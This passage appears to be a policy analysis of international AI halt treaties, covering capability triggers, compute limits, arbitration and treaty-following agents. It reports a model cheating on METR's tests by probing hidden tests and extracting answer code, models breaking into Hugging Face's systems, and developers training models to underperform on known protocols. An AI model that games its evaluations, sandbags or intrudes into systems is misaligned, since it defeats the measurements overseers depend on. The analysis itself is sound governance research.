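| Council of Europe convention, Article 16(4) | A party considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Each party | Each party; the Conference can recommend a reading | The parties negotiate, and each keeps its own view meanwhile |
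| Scher and colleagues, permission to train | A planned run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | The inspectors, using the Technical Body's list of techniques | The run does not start |
| Scher and colleagues, accusations | Suspected training or research in breach of the limits | The Technical Body and each country's intelligence services | The Executive Council, by consensus | The United States or China can block a finding; any party may act on "credible evidence" |
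| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft | Much the same limits | An international agency, with help from the parties | A council of fifteen, by majority | The majority decides, but a party may still act on "credible evidence" |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A model above the compute threshold poses unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes, probably each for its own country's models | The institutes, with no voting rule | The proposal has no procedure |
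| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | A rival appears to be seeking dominance through AI | Each state, about its rivals | Each state | A state may disable the project, and its rival may retaliate |
| White House accord | No halt threshold in the reported terms | The company and its outside auditor | The company | The company decides |
| US–China dialogue | None announced | Each government | Each government | The two governments talk |
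| UN scientific panel | None | The panel, for AI in general | Nobody, since it applies no rule | Governments may ignore the report |

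## What would states disagree about when an AI capability trigger is near?

Under most of these texts, a government would eventually have to decide for itself whether an AI system had crossed a threshold, and tests from 2026 suggest how hard that could be. The invented halt clause requires a party to suspend training once a system on its territory succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. In June 2026 an independent tester measured almost exactly this for an American model and got three results, one below 24 hours and two above.

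### One model, three results

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports a model's "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

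The time horizon depended on what METR did with the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | The 24-hour clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
| Leave those attempts out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Met |

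METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a scale that reads 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when the same person wears boots.

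If the clause had been in force and the model was on American territory, the United States would have been the accused. American officials could have cited the 11.3-hour figure and METR's standard rule, while Chinese officials could have cited either of the other figures in the same post.

They would have disagreed first about the word "completes". A student who steals the answers has not completed an exam in the ordinary sense, which favours the American reading that cheated tasks don't count. The treaty's purpose favours the Chinese reading that they do, because a model that can break into its own test may be more dangerous than one that can't. The Vienna Convention does not rank ordinary meaning against purpose, but the American reading is probably better, since the clause covers software tasks and not break-ins. Under that reading, though, the more a model cheats, the lower it scores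 and the longer its developer is allowed to keep training.

Chinese officials could have accepted the standard rule and still argued that the model might have passed 24 hours, because the interval of 5 to 40 hours includes 24. METR believes that cheating rates depend partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a tester might also change the result by rewording the instructions.

Besides its own test, METR considered other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was sensible, but OpenAI's scores would not have reassured a government that distrusted the company. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review, but it also warns the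 public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, and Beijing would probably have quoted that warning.

### Two scores on the same day

A model's score can depend on the testing method even when the model doesn't cheat. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model.

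The difference comes from the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and controls what the model can carry forward. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

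Astra's score also depended on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before acting. Across these settings, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and never below 96.7 percent with the adapter. If a treaty had set a trigger at 90 percent on this benchmark, Astra would have reached it at every setting with the adapter and at none in the Standard harness. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure software work, so the scores don't show whether Astra met the 24-hour clause. But that clause also doesn't specify what equipment the system gets.

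ARC Prize considers both scores valid. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker built for it. The adapter score is more relevant to a halt, because a developer that wanted to do something dangerous would use the best tools it had. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, likewise calls for testing with the highest-capability settings and the best available supporting software, and it treats any single result as a lower bound.

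Developers may prefer whichever test set-up suits them. OpenAI disputed the official set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly. With OpenAI's own harness, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. A company wants a high score on a public ranking, but if a high score could trigger a halt, the same company would have a reason to defend the official set-up because it produces lower scores. Its government might do so on its behalf.

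People also repeat scores without the test conditions. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Astra had used the adapter and Sol the Standard harness. TNW admits that it published the same comparison. An official relying on press reports could easily accuse another country based on such a number.

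### OpenAI's own halt rule

No government has yet had to judge a trigger like this under a treaty. The nearest evidence comes from AI developers, several of which have written policies with capability thresholds and apply them to their own models. The comparison is imperfect because a company can rewrite its policy without asking its competitors, and breaks no treaty if it ignores the policy. But like a state whose treaty obligations no court rules on, the company interprets the threshold, examines its own conduct and decides what to do.

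Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group appointed by the company's leadership reviews the test results and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has reached the level. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

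OpenAI had to apply this rule to Astra in August 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The two reasons were the evidence about Astra and a recent incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

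OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the host computer. The announcement also said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August.

OpenAI's reading of its own rule is at least defensible. The rule applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI said that it had put new requirements in place before the large run resumed. One could still argue that "halt further development" means a complete stop, and that OpenAI broke the rule by continuing some work on Astra throughout August. Under either reading, the trouble is that OpenAI itself decided when the model had reached the threshold, which safeguards were adequate, and whether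 it had them.

OpenAI was also changing the rule while applying it. In its 2025 framework, the company expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still doing so on 18 August. A single party to a treaty could not rewrite the text alone, although it might reach a similar result by reinterpreting it.

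To its credit, OpenAI slowed down before it had made a formal finding. It wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. So a party that judges itself will sometimes accept delays and expense while it is still unsure. But OpenAI chose how much to pause and for how long, and a rival government might have wanted a much broader or longer pause.

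### Near the border

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had to judge a closer case involving chemical and biological weapons. It has two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

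Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (June 2026) that its model Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but "near the border". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These findings are compatible because a model can help experts a great deal without replacing them.

Some of the evidence pointed towards CB-2. In one exercise, six teams had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an AI specialist. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. The graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

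But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results, because AI often does worse in real work than in tests. Anthropic had not been able to check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

A rival could have looked at the same evidence and decided Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic itself thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. More testing would not settle whether a few areas are enough, because that depends on what the threshold means.

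Anthropic treated doubt differently at the two thresholds. It was not fully confident that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, but it classified the model as CB-1 by default because it saw no compelling evidence to the contrary. It was also unsure about CB-2, but there it classified the model as below the threshold. The stronger evidence for CB-1 explains part of the difference. But the company also chose the rule for handling doubt, which can decide the result when a model is near a threshold.

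A company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. Anthropic still took precautions at CB-2. It released a version called Fable 5 to the public with filters on advanced biology, and restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users. In its report on a later successor, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that model to be below CB-2 as well, "with some uncertainty".

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

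Anthropic once made a promise much like a halt condition. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* describes the new language as softer, with an emphasis on managing risk and publishing evaluations.

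Anthropic's main reason was competition. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical essay, quotes the new policy's argument that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic had also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Governments in a halt treaty would also face competition and ambiguous thresholds.

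According to the essay, Anthropic would now pause only if its leaders decided that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the danger was material. A developer in second place would therefore not have to stop, and companies can honestly disagree about who is first. Governments could too, especially if they kept their best systems secret.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, answers that the policy had always included a warning that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but concedes that it was easy to get a different impression. Both sides have a point, because the text allowed the change but people had relied on the promise. In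 April, according to Anthropic's log of changes, the company began allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, to request external review of its risk reports.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions resemble the legal limits on countermeasures, though the rival has broken no promise to OpenAI, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

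### What is an accusation worth?

This invented example shows how much an outsider could learn from two governments' statements. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an American system has passed the 24-hour mark. If it has, there is a 70 percent chance that American officials say so and a 90 percent chance that Chinese officials do. If it hasn't, there is a 5 percent chance that American officials wrongly say it has and a 20 percent chance that Chinese officials do. The Americans leave more crossings unreported because admitting one would force their own developers to stop. The Chinese raise more false alarms because they have less information and more to fear. The errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one government doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

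In 200 hypothetical cases like this, the system has passed the trigger in 100 and hasn't in the other 100. When it has, the chance that China accuses and the United States denies is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which gives 27 cases. When it hasn't, the chance is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, which gives 19. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| What they say | Cases where it has passed | Cases where it hasn't | Chance that it has passed |
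|---|---|---|---|
| Both say it has passed | 63 | 1 | 98% |
| China says so, the United States denies it | 27 | 19 | 59% |
| The United States says so, China doubts it | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| Both say it hasn't | 3 | 76 | 4% |

The two governments disagree in 57 of the 200 cases. When China accuses and the United States denies, the chance that the system has passed the trigger is only about 59 percent, compared with 50 percent at the start. When both governments find that it has passed, the chance is about 98 percent.

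China's accusation alone would have raised the chance to 82 percent. The American denial cancels most of that increase, bringing the chance down to 59 percent. Everyone knows that the United States has a motive to deny, but its denial still counts as evidence because American officials in this example admit most crossings. If they admitted 90 percent of them instead of 70, an accusation met by a denial would leave only a 32 percent chance that the system had passed. A government with a record of admitting bad news can therefore clear itself more easily when it is innocent. China could also make its accusations more credible by raising fewer false alarms. If it raised them 5 percent of the time instead of 20, and American officials still admitted 70 percent of crossings, the chance after an accusation and a denial would be 85 percent instead of 59.

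These results depend heavily on the invented numbers. If the starting chance were 20 percent, an accusation met by a denial would raise it to only about 26 percent. The calculation also assumes that the two governments make independent errors, but both might rely on the same METR report and repeat its mistakes. In that case, the probability after they agreed would be lower than 98 percent. In a real dispute, nobody would know these probabilities, and each government would have its own estimate of how honest the other was.

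### Doubt favours training

Under the Lake Lanoux award, American developers could carry on in the contested cases as long as their government had reached its view reasonably and in good faith. Relying on METR's standard rule would look reasonable because METR had the rule before anyone knew the result, but the government would look less sincere if it chose that rule only after seeing all three figures.

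In 27 of the 46 contested cases, though, the system has passed and the United States is in breach while its developers carry on. China would not know which cases these were when deciding whether to respond. If it took countermeasures in all 46, it would be wrong in 19 of them, or about 41 percent, and its sincere belief that there had been a breach would not excuse it. Never responding to a denied accusation would leave 27 real breaches unanswered. A government that saw the treaty as protection against a catastrophe might well accept a 41 percent chance of acting unlawfully.

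### Resuming training as a countermeasure

China may be unable to respond in the obvious way, by suspending its own halt, because the invented clause requires each party to stop only when a system on its own territory passes the mark. If no Chinese system has passed it, Chinese developers are already free to train. Beijing could announce that it will ignore the trigger when a Chinese system reaches it, but that would only be a threat of a future breach.

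If a Chinese system has passed the capability test and its developers have stopped, China can let them resume at its own risk. This countermeasure is therefore mainly available to countries near the frontier. A clause that made every party stop once any system passed would make the countermeasure available to all of them, but one disputed result could then lead many countries to restart training.

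The resumed training would have to be proportionate. China might allow one run about as large as the disputed American run. But if the Chinese model turned out much stronger than the American one, the United States would call the response excessive, and the two governments would need to compare the models' capabilities, which they already could not agree how to measure.

Resumed training would also be hard to reverse. China could later delete the model, but it could not recover stolen copies or undo what the model had helped to build. Countermeasures need to be reversible only "as far as possible", so a tribunal might accept resumed training if nothing milder could have worked. China would find resumed training harder to justify if it could have withheld something else first.

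Withholding test results would be easier to undo, but it could make the original dispute worse. Suppose, in the invented example, that China stopped sharing its results and the United States did the same. With less information about American systems, China might raise false alarms 40 percent of the time instead of 20. If China then accused the United States and the United States denied it, the chance that the system had passed would be only 42 percent, lower than before either government spoke.

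China would also have little time to decide. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to its finding that Astra was Critical, while suspending a treaty usually requires three months' notice, even under Article 60(2)(c). If China had given notice about GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of METR's post, OpenAI would have announced its finding about the stronger Astra before the notice period ended. China would therefore have good reason to claim special urgency or to choose countermeasures instead. If better tests later showed that Sol had never passed 24 hours, China might owe the United States reparation, but Chinese developers would keep what they had learned.

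## Can a halt be written so that less depends on each state's own judgment?

Much of the trouble in the invented dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol came from the 24-hour clause, which didn't specify which tools the system gets, how to score an attempt in which it cheats, or what happens while the governments argue. Better drafting can settle some of this in advance. A duty to notify and consult makes governments explain their judgments but still lets them make those judgments. Stronger options range from counting computer operations, which still leaves each government in charge of its own developers, to accepting an arbitrator who can order a training run to stop.

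### Counting operations instead of judging ability

A drafter could use training compute as a proxy for what a system can do:

> No Party shall permit a training run on its territory that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations.

Under this version, officials need to know only the size of the training run, which a developer can estimate in advance and an inspector can check against the chips. They don't have to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol "completed" a task by cheating. Arms-control treaties have long used numbers for this reason. As Scher and colleagues point out, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships and listed by name the ships that each navy had to scrap. Such a list left governments little room to claim a different interpretation.

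Governments could still disagree about the facts if one suspected another of hiding chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about two years to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. At the same efficiency, 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about 12 days.

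Most of the disagreement would move to the number itself. More testing may show whether a system can do 24-hour tasks, but no test of a single system can settle whether the limit should be 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>23</sup>, because that depends on how much risk to accept. Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) put the largest cluster that could go unmonitored at about eight H100 chips. The draft published three months later allows 16, but says that eight might be necessary.

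Any compute limit also goes out of date, because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy had halved about every eight months (plausibly 5 to 14) between 2012 and 2023. The rate may have changed, and predicting text is not the same as doing software work. But if the estimate still held, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, within the 10<sup>24</sup> limit after 16 months.

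The parties would therefore have to keep revising the limit. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for a review in Geneva at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler's argument for revisions as often as every couple of months. This table shows how many times too high a limit would become after a review that set it correctly.

| Compute needed halves every | After two months | After a year |
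|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 8 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 14 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |

Governments could disagree about which row is right, and a country with unusually efficient algorithms would gain from leaving the limit alone. The treaty could instead lower the limit automatically, by about 8 percent a month at the middle rate, unless the parties agreed on another figure. It could also ban research into more efficient training, as Scher and colleagues propose, but Scher says such a ban would be difficult to verify and considers this one of the plan's weak points.

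This still improves on the original clause, because governments would argue about a number that applies to everyone, usually before anyone is accused, and the old number would remain in force until they agreed on a new one.

However, compute is a rough guide to danger. A compute limit can stop a harmless medical model and let through a small dangerous one. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but then somebody has to judge what a system is really for. A new way of prompting can also make an old model much more capable without any training run.

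### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Parties that want to keep a trigger based on ability could fix how to measure it:

> A Party shall suspend training of a system if the central estimate of its time horizon is 24 hours or more. Testers shall use the highest reasoning setting and the developer's own tools, and shall count cheating as failure. If the system cheats in more than 5 percent of attempts, the Party shall suspend training until testers obtain a valid result.

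Beijing could no longer cite the 71-hour or 270-hour results for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the scoring rule leaves only the 11.3-hour result. It also could not cite the top of the confidence interval. But if Sol had cheated in more than 5 percent of attempts, American developers would have had to stop anyway while the testers fixed the test. The last sentence of the clause removes the advantage a model would otherwise gain by cheating.

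A developer who knows the protocol can train a system to do badly on it, so the testers would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly. Somebody would have to choose the new tasks and decide whether they were as hard as the old ones. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that take 24 hours would also require 7,200 hours of skilled work.

An agreed test may still measure the wrong thing. As Scholefield and colleagues report, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting with a result that would persuade any policymaker, such as a controlled trial with real novices, and working backwards from it to design tests.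 Governments would find such a result harder to dismiss, but it would probably take longer to get.

### Agreed readings and reported facts

No protocol covers every case, so the parties could also create a joint commission with the power to adopt binding interpretations, much as the American-Soviet commission on missile defence agreed on what "in an ABM mode" meant. The commission would work best early, before anyone knew whose system an interpretation would affect. It could record how the treaty applies to hypothetical cases, such as a model that hands half of a task to another model.

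But a consensus rule would again let a government close to the threshold block any interpretation. Majority voting removes that veto, but it binds some governments to interpretations they voted against, and many governments will refuse to join on those terms.

A technical body can report facts without saying whether anyone has broken the treaty, as the test-ban monitors do. Governments accept such a body more easily because it never declares them guilty. This leaves them to draw the conclusion, but drafters can write most of it into the treaty. For instance, the treaty could require training to stop if the body reports a success rate of 50 percent or more.

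The body still has some influence over the result if it chooses the tests. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Technical Body decides how to test models and may change its methods. A government that disliked a result could challenge the choice of method. It would be safer for the parties to agree on the protocol first and let the body apply it.

### Stopping before the argument is over

Under the choices so far, training mostly continues until someone establishes that it must stop. The parties could reverse this:

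> If a Party notifies another, with its evidence, that a system on the other's territory may have passed the 24-hour mark, the other Party shall suspend that system's training. Training may resume only when both Parties agree.

The Iran snapback similarly reversed the veto. Scher and colleagues also apply the idea on a smaller scale. A party that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it and may restart it only with the Technical Body's approval, and factories that the coalition cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible.

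With this clause in force, American officials could not keep Sol in training just by citing the 11.3-hour result, because they would have to persuade Beijing too. In the invented figures for 200 cases, the system has passed in 100. If training stops only when the home government admits that its system has passed, it stops in 70 of those 100 cases, and wrongly in 5 of the other 100. If training stops when either government says the system has passed, it stops in 97 of the first 100 cases, and wrongly in 24 of the others.

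But the clause also gives China a new reason to accuse, because an accusation now stops a competitor. If Chinese officials raised false alarms 60 percent of the time instead of 20, training would stop wrongly in 62 of the 100 harmless cases. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, so a wrongful pause of that length could erase the American lead. The treaty could discourage false alarms by making the accuser suspend its own comparable training for as long as the accusation stands.

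### An arbitrator who can act quickly

An arbitrator could lift a mistaken pause, or impose a justified one, without either government's agreement. This leaves the least to each state's own judgment, because the arbitrator decides what the treaty's words mean and what happened, and can order interim measures before deciding either. The parties would have to appoint the arbitrators when the treaty begins, because a tribunal can order interim measures only once it exists, as the Air Services arbitrators recognised.

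The law of the sea shows how this can work. In 2003 Malaysia complained that Singapore's land reclamation was harming the waters between them. The two countries had not yet formed an arbitral tribunal, so the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled on the request for interim measures, in just under five weeks. It let the work continue, but ordered the governments to set up a group of independent experts and told Singapore not to build in ways that might cause irreparable harm to Malaysia's rights. The two countries settled in 2005. An arbitrator under an AI halt agreement could likewise let a developer finish a small training run but forbid it to enlarge or release the model until testers had reported.

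Five weeks would often be too slow, since OpenAI reached its finding on Astra in less time. A treaty could require an interim ruling within three days, but the arbitrators would then have very little evidence. A binding ruling also doesn't guarantee compliance. China refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and it rejected the award in 2016.

### Reasons to leave the judgment with governments

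A government could accept that all these devices work and still prefer to judge for itself. A treaty without a judge is easier to sign, and a weak treaty that includes the United States and China may restrain them more than a strong one that neither joins. Letting each state judge for itself also limits the effect of mistakes, since a tribunal's misreading may bind every party.

Outside judges also need to see things that companies and armies want to hide. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. Their Technical Body can ask for copies of a model during and after training, and it must share everything it receives with Washington and Beijing. That duty is hard to reconcile with Article XIII, which gives no party access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Article XIII is more specific and would probably prevail, but an American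 company might not want to depend on that.

States can also act faster on their own judgment. A government that learns of a danger through a secret source can stop a developer the same day, without first proving the danger to foreigners. A neutral body might also fall under the control of its most powerful members. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would at first pay for the coalition's regular budget and choose the Technical Body's head. Brazil or India might reasonably doubt that such a body would rule against either of them.

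The argument from speed is the easiest to answer, because under any of these clauses a government can still stop its own developers earlier than the treaty requires. The government gives up only the power to decide alone that they may continue. A halt that begins on notice also starts sooner than one that waits for the accused government to be convinced.

Secrecy is a harder problem, but inspectors can learn a lot without reading anyone's code. Scher notes that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a large data centre is hard to hide. Inspectors might also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could run existing models but training a large new model across groups would be very inefficient. He says this research is at an early stage, and better methods of training across distant chips could defeat the limits.

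A government that judges its own developers is at least as partial as any international body. The parties can reduce the risk of capture by having different states appoint the arbitrators and by giving technical staff narrow questions with numerical answers. They should also let each state keep stricter rules at home, in case a captured body declares a dangerous system safe.

The objection about consent remains, because governments that consider AI vital to their security may refuse to let anyone else decide. They would probably be most willing to let others measure compute and run agreed tests, and least willing to give up the decision to leave the treaty. A draft that assigns measurement and testing to others but lets each state decide whether to withdraw, with a notice period, seems the most likely to attract signatures while still limiting what a government can deny.

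### AI agents that follow treaties

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Matthijs Maas and co-authors propose that AI agents make part of the judgment about what a treaty allows. They expect governments to hand more and more work to these agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an instruction, or its own way of carrying one out, would breach a chosen treaty. Under a halt, for example, an agent that manages a state's data centres would refuse to assign chips to a banned training run.

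Without such a design, an agent built to serve its government but not to follow the law might break a treaty because that seemed useful, even if nobody had ordered it to. Other governments could not easily tell this from a deliberate violation. Maas and co-authors also cite experiments in which machines carried out requests to cheat far more often than people did. Human officials may refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it, and a government that replaced them with obedient agents would lose that check.

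The proposal has two versions, which differ in who would interpret the treaty for the agent. In one, the agent applies the Vienna Convention rules itself. Its reading would guide its own behaviour and bind nobody else, so this is still auto-interpretation, but done by software. Maas and co-authors doubt that governments would deploy agents that ignored national interests when several readings were defensible. A Chinese agent might therefore read "training" narrowly while an American one read it broadly.

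Governments could also try to manipulate each other's agents. The parties' own practice counts as evidence under the Vienna rules, so a government could fill the internet with false records of it. Maas and co-authors point to a pro-Russian network that has published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. The parties could guard against this by restricting their agents to an authenticated archive.

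In the other version, the treaty creates an arbitral body whose interpretations the agents follow. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so agents on both sides would have the same precedents. This version is better for a halt, but it requires the same consent as ordinary arbitration. If the United States and China accepted such a body, they would already have solved much of the problem. The agents' main contribution would be applying its rulings faster and more consistently than officials do.

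An agent also depends on the information it receives. If officials told it that a run used 10<sup>23</sup> operations when it used 10<sup>25</sup>, it might approve the run while complying with the treaty as it interpreted it. The proposal mainly covers agents that states deploy, but private companies train most frontier models. A treaty would therefore have to make governments impose the same design on companies. Even then, people could start a run themselves or use an unrestricted agent in a hidden data centre.

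Maas and co-authors accept that today's agents are too unreliable for this and that states still lack a dependable way to verify one another's agents. They also worry that a very capable agent could justify a violation well enough that human lawyers would miss the flaw. Before relying on such agents, two governments could at least give them the same few hundred invented cases and compare the answers. If one country's agent allowed developers to refine existing models and the other's did not, the governments would learn that they disagreed about what "training" means before either accused the other of a breach.
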